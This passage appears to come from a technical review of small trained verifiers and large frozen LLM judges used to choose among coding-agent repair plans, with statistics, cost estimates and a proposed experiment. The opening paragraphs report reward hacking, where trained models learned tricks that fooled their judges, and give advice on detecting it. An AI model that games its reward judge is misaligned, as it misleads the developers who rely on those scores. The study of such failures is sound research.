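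Both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 are large frozen judges, so freezing a judge's weights doesn't prevent it from being fooled. Liu and colleagues also used Qwen3-4B as the reward without training it further. Its scores for the answers climbed quickly, but those from gpt-oss-120b improved little. The study therefore gives no reason to expect a frozen judge to be a safer reward than a trained one. It also can't establish that the reasoning judges produced better chat models, because the gold-standard judge that scored those models was fooled.

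Agnihotri and Kapoor report a more hopeful result in mathematics. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on scores from their company's verifier, which is built on Qwen3.8-27B. They had calibrated the verifier on 1,024 labels and kept it fixed throughout training. The model's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost matching the 76.9% achieved by training on the answer key. Random rewards added only 0.65 points, so the verifier's scores caused most of the gain. The verifier's expected calibration error on the model's own answers was 0.074, and the researchers saw no sign that the model had exploited the verifier.

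That training lasted only 100 steps and produced 25,600 answers. The sudden rise in Liu and colleagues' experiment came after at least 700 steps, with 1,024 or more answers per step, so a longer run might have exposed a weakness. The verifier also became overconfident when the model trained only on problems it mostly failed. In that case, the verifier gave answers a 28% chance of being correct on average, but only 17% were.

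A team that trains an agent against a verifier needs a separate measure of whether the agent is improving. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends tracking the distribution of scores, disagreement between verifiers, and outputs that score unusually high but have little independent support. For a repair agent, the clearest warning would be an average score that rises while the share of repairs passing their tests does not. A second language model is a weaker check than running the repairs, since a chat model trained against a 4-billion-parameter judge learned tricks that also worked on GPT-4.1.

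## From pairwise accuracy to the plan chosen

Most comparisons of trained and frozen verifiers report pairwise accuracy, but a developer who carries out only one of four plans needs the top-scoring plan to work. How closely pairwise accuracy predicts whether it does depends on how many of the plans work and whether the verifier's errors are concentrated in a few repairs or spread across many.

### Choosing one plan in four

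Suppose that only Plan A works. Let the verifier's score for Plan A be a random draw from a normal distribution with mean δ and standard deviation 1, and let the other three scores come from the same distribution with mean 0. The difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation of √2, so

$$\text{pairwise accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sqrt 2}\right),$$

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal draw falls below x. An accuracy of 70% corresponds to δ = 0.74, and 78% to δ = 1.09. The verifier chooses Plan A if its score beats all three others, which has probability

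$$P = \int \varphi(x-\delta)\,\Phi(x)^3\,dx,$$

where φ is the normal density. This gives 47% for the first verifier and 58% for the second. Multiplying three pairwise accuracies together would give only 34% and 47%. That is too low because all three comparisons involve Plan A's score, and when it is high, Plan A tends to win all of them.

The table extends the calculation to repairs where more than one plan works. Its figures are the percent chance of choosing a working plan.

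| Working plans | Random choice | 70% pairwise accuracy | 78% pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 25 | 47.0 | 58.1 |
| 2 of 4 | 50 | 73.8 | 82.6 |
| 3 of 4 | 75 | 89.9 | 94.1 |

The better verifier's lead shrinks from 11 points to 4 as more of the plans work, and it disappears when all or none of them work. In the Terminal-Bench pool that Sun and colleagues used, only 36 of 89 tasks had both successes and failures, so an 11-point lead on those tasks would be a 4.5-point lead across all 89.

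Data from Kwok and colleagues give a rough check on the normal model. They divided the average score gap between successful and failed runs by its standard deviation and got 0.799 with 20 scoring levels. The model predicts a pairwise accuracy of Φ(0.799), or 78.8%, and they measured 77.5%. With a single scoring token, the model predicts 78.1% but they measured 73.1%, probably because coarse scores often tie, which the normal model doesn't allow for.

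The model also assumes that errors are independent. If the verifier scores short plans too highly, and Plans B, C and D are all short, it will tend to rank all three above Plan A or all three below it. In the extreme case, the failed plans always get identical scores, and the chance of choosing Plan A equals the pairwise accuracy, 70% or 78%.

At the other extreme, each bad choice involves only one wrong comparison. A verifier with 70% accuracy makes 0.9 errors per repair on average (30% of three comparisons), so it could choose a failing plan in up to 90% of repairs. A verifier with 78% accuracy could do so in up to 66%. The first verifier's success rate can therefore be from 10% to 70%, and the second's from 34% to 78%. These ranges overlap, so the verifier with lower pairwise accuracy may choose successful plans more often.

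Similar working plans instead lower the success rate. If two of the four plans work but are near-copies with the same score, the 70% verifier picks a working plan 56% of the time, down from 74% with independent scores.

An error that raises all four plans' scores equally doesn't affect the choice between those plans, but it matters when a developer compares plans for different repairs. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) trained several versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter reward model and used each to select the top-scoring 30% of answers from 1,123 prompts. The version with the highest pairwise accuracy within prompts reached 76.1%, against 75.3% for another version, but people had rated the answers it selected 0.12 points lower on a scale of 0 to 4. A maintainer with 40 faults and time to carry out only 12 plans would face the same problem.

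### What benchmark scores predict

Across a wide range of reward models, benchmark scores predict how well the models select responses. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mostly uses sets of four answers with one correct answer, so guessing scores 25%. In the same paper, 113 reward models chose the best of 16 responses on seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills, and their average benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with their average result. *RM-Bench* (2024) also found that higher benchmark scores went with larger best-of-N gains on code and mathematics. A correlation across so many models, good and bad, is less informative about which of two models will select better when their scores differ by a point or two.

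Benchmark scores are a poorer guide to training an agent. Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models to train a chat model, and those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similar results if they shared the chat model's model family and training data. Without that match, even high-scoring reward models often failed to help. Among the top reward models in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after training.

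Some benchmarks also overstate how well small judges choose among one model's attempts. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2025) compared 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Skywork-Critic, a trained judge. Their RewardBench scores differed by about four points. When choosing among ten responses from the same model, the small version achieved 3.9% of the possible gain over that model's default response, and the large version achieved 17.7%. Many RewardBench pairs come from two different models, so a judge can often use differences in style to choose between them. Four plans from one agent have fewer such differences.

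Easy comparisons can hide the same weakness. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 chat prompts. On pairs without ties, GPT-5 agreed with the reference scores 67.6% of the time, but it picked the best answer for only 31.6% of prompts and achieved 21.0% of the possible gain over random choice. About two thirds of the pairs had tied scores. If each tie counts as half right, pairwise accuracy falls to 55.2%. At that accuracy, the normal model predicts that the judge will choose the best answer 30% of the time.

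When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each set, agreement rose to 88.2% and the share of the possible gain to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at separating the original four answers. A pairwise test for repair plans should therefore use plans that one agent actually drafted. It should also count ties; *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) treats a tie on one side as half an error.

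The number of candidates matters too. *RMGAP* (2026) reports best-of-N accuracy separately from pairwise accuracy because a single wrong comparison can lead to the wrong choice. In *SWE-World* (2026), a coding agent solved 55.0% of SWE-bench Verified tasks with one attempt. Choosing among eight attempts, one trained verifier raised this to 68.2%, while two others reached only 59.4% and 59.6%. One of those two stopped improving at around five attempts. A developer who plans to choose among four candidates should therefore test the verifier on sets of four.

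### Scoring plans separately or in pairs

In *To Reason or to Fabricate*, Lin, Zhang and Feng (2026) tested whether three small prompted judges could tell genuine reasoning from reasoning that a model had written after seeing the answer, using labels from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Two of the three judges were near chance at pointwise scoring and much better at pairwise comparison. The last column shows how often a judge's top choice was good when the judge ranked by pairwise comparison.

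| Judge | Pointwise accuracy (%) | Pairwise: good ranked above bad (%) | Pairwise: top choice good (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 52.8 | 68.0 | 72.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 53.9 | 73.2 | 86.9 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 78.2 | 78.4 | 84.7 |

The smallest judge is the exception, so size alone doesn't explain the failures. The columns also measure different things. Absolute accuracy requires a cutoff between good and bad, which a ranking doesn't need. And Lin and colleagues made the pairwise task easier by including a solution written with access to the answer, which served as an example of bad reasoning.

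Other studies differ on which format is better. Zhou and colleagues found that comparing pairs usually beat single ratings across judges with 7 to 70 billion parameters, partly because some judges gave all ten responses the same high rating. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) found no significant difference overall. Many of the models it tested also gave every response the same score, but Qwen 2.5 72B, which varied its scores, did better with single ratings on one criterion.

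Landesberg found that comparing answers directly helped in one test but hurt in another. On 7,000 pairs, direct comparison raised GPT-5's share of the possible gain from 21.1% to 61.2%, mainly by breaking ties. But when GPT-4.1-mini chose among four answers, it achieved 26.2% of the possible gain by scoring each answer separately and only 12.3% by comparing all six pairs, which also used 2.4 times as many tokens. GPT-5 also did worse with pairs when choosing among four answers, achieving 68.6% instead of 79.8%. The four-answer tests used only 100 and 40 prompts, so the sizes of these differences are uncertain.

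A judge forced to choose between two answers can break a tie without adding information. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini gave two sets of answers average scores within 0.4 points of each other on a ten-point scale. When the models compared the same answers directly, they still picked winners, but they often changed their picks when asked again.

Small pairwise judges may also fail to return a usable verdict. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested two trained pairwise judges on answers that GPT-4o had labelled. The 4-billion-parameter judge gave a readable verdict on 63% of pairs and was right on only 51% of those. The 8-billion-parameter judge gave a readable verdict on 40% of pairs and was right on 58% of those. A probe on a 1.7-billion-parameter model scored each answer separately and ordered 92% of the same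 pairs correctly, though it had probably learned from similar labels.

The probe's result suggests that small models can score candidates separately if they are trained to. A Bradley–Terry reward model can also do this, because it learns from pairs but scores each plan once, with few exact ties. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) explains that pairs help because answers to different questions differ in many ways at once, so separate labels don't show which difference decided the rating. That difference is easier to find between two versions of an answer to the same question. The case for pairwise ranking is therefore strongest for small judges that are only prompted, not trained.

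### How many tasks a comparison needs

Differences between verifiers are often smaller than the standard error, which is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ for a success rate *p* on *n* independent tasks. On the 1,171 pairs that Wang and colleagues collected for Plan-RewardBench, the standard error is 1.3 points at 70% accuracy, larger than the 0.8-point gap between the best prompted judge and the best reward model. On the 89 tasks that Rahman and colleagues used to test Scout, it scored 90.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 84.3%, a difference of about five tasks. Assuming the two rates are independent, the difference has a standard error of 5.0 points and a 95% interval from about −4 to +16 points.

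The same formula shows how large a test set should be. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference *d* at the usual 5% significance level, with separate test sets for the two verifiers, each set needs

$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{d^2}$$

pairs. Separating 70% from 73% takes about 3,550 pairs per verifier.

Testing both verifiers on the same pairs usually takes fewer. McNemar's test ignores every pair that both get right or both get wrong, since these don't show which verifier is better. If only the first verifier is right on *b* pairs and only the second on *c*, the test statistic is

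$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}},$$

and values beyond ±1.96 are significant. When *b* + *c* is small, it is safer to calculate how often fair coin tosses would give a split at least as uneven. The required number of pairs is now about 7.85ψ/d², where ψ is the share of pairs on which exactly one verifier is right. If ψ is 15%, separating 70% from 73% takes about 1,300 pairs. The saving depends on the verifiers making many of the same errors. With independent errors, ψ would be 41%, and the paired test would need as many pairs as the unpaired one.

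Scout and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose from the same candidates, so a paired test is appropriate. This test depends on how many tasks there were on which only Scout chose a successful run, and how many on which only Gemini did. Rahman and colleagues report success rates, which give the difference between these counts, about five on Terminal-Bench, but not the counts themselves. Even the most favourable split, 5 to 0, gives a p-value of 0.06, and 10 to 5 gives 0.30, so Scout's lead on Terminal-Bench can't be significant on its own. Scout's 11-task lead on the 500 software repairs would be significant only if there were at most about 25 tasks on which one verifier chose a successful run and the other didn't.

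Sun and colleagues do report the splits for an experiment in which an agent worked with and without their verifier's feedback. The first number in each split counts the tasks the agent solved only with the verifier, and the second counts those it solved only without it.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Solved without | Solved with | Split | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 87 | 63 | 73 | 16 to 6 | 0.052 |
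| CyberGym (software vulnerabilities) | 50 | 37 | 45 | 11 to 3 | 0.057 |
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 12 | 8 | 11 | 3 to 0 | 0.25 |

None of the three results is significant by itself, but together they give a split of 30 to 9 (p = 0.001), which is good evidence that the feedback helped on this mix of tasks. Each task had only one run per condition, so some of the disagreements come from variation between the agent's runs.

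A verifier's result also depends on which candidates the agent happened to produce. *Blind Spots* reduces this noise by collecting 32 attempts per task and averaging the verifier's success over every possible subset of a given size. This makes better use of each task but doesn't replace having more tasks.

### What each choice costs

A small trained verifier has a large initial cost and then costs very little per decision. If *F* is the cost of the labels and training, and the two verifiers cost $c_{\text{large}}$ and $c_{\text{small}}$ per decision, the small one has paid for itself after

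$$\frac{F}{c_{\text{large}} - c_{\text{small}}}$$

decisions. Suppose a reviewer earning $50 an hour spends three minutes on each of 4,000 pairs. The labels then cost $10,000, and $100 of computing for the training brings *F* to $10,100. If tests supply the labels, 2,000 agent runs at $1 each plus the same training cost $2,100.

The table's cost for the large judge is based on Landesberg's token counts for GPT-5 on chat answers and an assumed average price of $5 per million tokens. The small model's cost is an assumed tenth of a cent per decision. The last row multiplies the token count per comparison by the 120 calls that Kwok and colleagues' tournament can need for four plans.

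| How the large judge ranks four plans | Tokens | Cost per decision | Break-even, human labels | Break-even, test labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores each plan once | 4,500 | 2.3 cents | 469,000 decisions | 97,000 decisions |
| Compares every pair once | 9,300 | 4.6 cents | 223,000 decisions | 46,000 decisions |
| Tournament with repeats and three criteria | 185,000 | 93 cents | 10,900 decisions | 2,300 decisions |

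Few maintainers will ever choose between plans 223,000 times, although a company that runs a coding agent for many customers might. The tournament lowers the break-even point because it uses so many calls. Long inputs would lower it too, so a small verifier recovers its cost after fewer choices on full trajectories than on short plans.

Falling prices favour the large judge. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Suppose a developer makes *D* decisions a year and keeps switching to the cheapest judge of the same quality. If the small model saves Δ per decision today, and that saving shrinks at the same rate, the total it can ever save is

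$$D\Delta\int_0^\infty 13^{-t}\,dt = \frac{D\Delta}{\ln 13} \approx 0.39\,D\Delta.$$

That is less than five months of savings at today's prices. With human labels and one comparison per pair, the small verifier would never pay for itself below about 571,000 decisions a year. This calculation probably overstates the effect of falling judge prices somewhat, since the estimated decline is for general benchmarks and each new judge needs testing. But the labels may also need replacing when the agent changes, and the price of reviewers' time isn't falling 13-fold each year.

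For real repairs, accuracy usually matters far more than either price. When one plan in four works, the verifier with 78% pairwise accuracy chooses it 11 points more often than the one with 70%. If a working repair saves an hour and a reviewer catches all the bad plans, this improvement is worth about $5.50 per repair, more than 100 times the 4.6 cents for the judge. Saving on the judge makes sense only if the cheaper verifier chooses almost as well. In another of Landesberg's tests, which used GPT-5.2's scores as the reference, a judge that cost one-seventh as much as GPT-5.2 achieved 52% of the possible gain, and one that cost 1/35 as much achieved 2%.

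### A direct test

No published study compares small trained verifiers and large frozen judges on the same agent plans, with the same labels and the results of carrying the plans out. An experiment to do this could work as follows:

1. An agent drafts four plans for each of several thousand software repairs. The researchers set aside whole projects for testing, and add a smaller test set with a different kind of task and another with a different agent.
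2. The agent carries out every plan three times in a fresh copy of the project, since a good plan can fail through careless execution. Hidden tests decide whether each repair works, and people check a sample of the results.
3. Every method gets the same labelled pairs from the training projects, at budgets of 1,000, 4,000 and 10,000. The labels used to choose prompts, layers or thresholds count towards the budget.
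4. The methods include a small and a large model, each both prompted and fine-tuned. The large frozen model also gets a learned rubric, a probe and fitted weights for its criteria. The prompted models rank the plans both separately and in pairs.
5. Each verifier sees only the task and the four plans, in random order, and chooses one. The main result is the success rate of the chosen plans, alongside random choice and the oracle. Pairwise accuracy, ties and cost are secondary.

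*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) uses part of this design for chat. It generates eight answers to each of 1,000 held-out prompts and reuses those answers for every method, label budget and random seed. But two other reward models grade the chosen answers, so the results could reflect biases that the verifiers and graders share. Judging plans by executed repairs would avoid this problem.

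The main comparison, fixed in advance, should be between the small trained model and the large frozen one with fitted parameters, both using 4,000 labels. If exactly one of them chooses a working plan on 25% of repairs, detecting a five-point difference takes about 780 repairs with both working and failing plans. If 40% of repairs are mixed in this way, as in Sun and colleagues' pool, the test needs about 1,950 repairs, 7,800 plans and 23,400 runs. Averaging three runs per plan would reduce the noise, so a somewhat smaller test might be enough. If each training repair has one working plan, and so gives three labelled pairs, the 4,000 labels would take about 1,330 more repairs and 5,300 more plans, or 16,000 more runs if the agent carries out each plan three times.

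Training each small model with at least five random seeds, and on different samples of the labels, would show how much of its result is due to chance. The researchers could then compare methods by resampling whole repairs, so that each repair's four plans stay together. Publishing each method's choice and outcome for every repair would let others run paired tests between any two methods, which they can't do with success rates alone.
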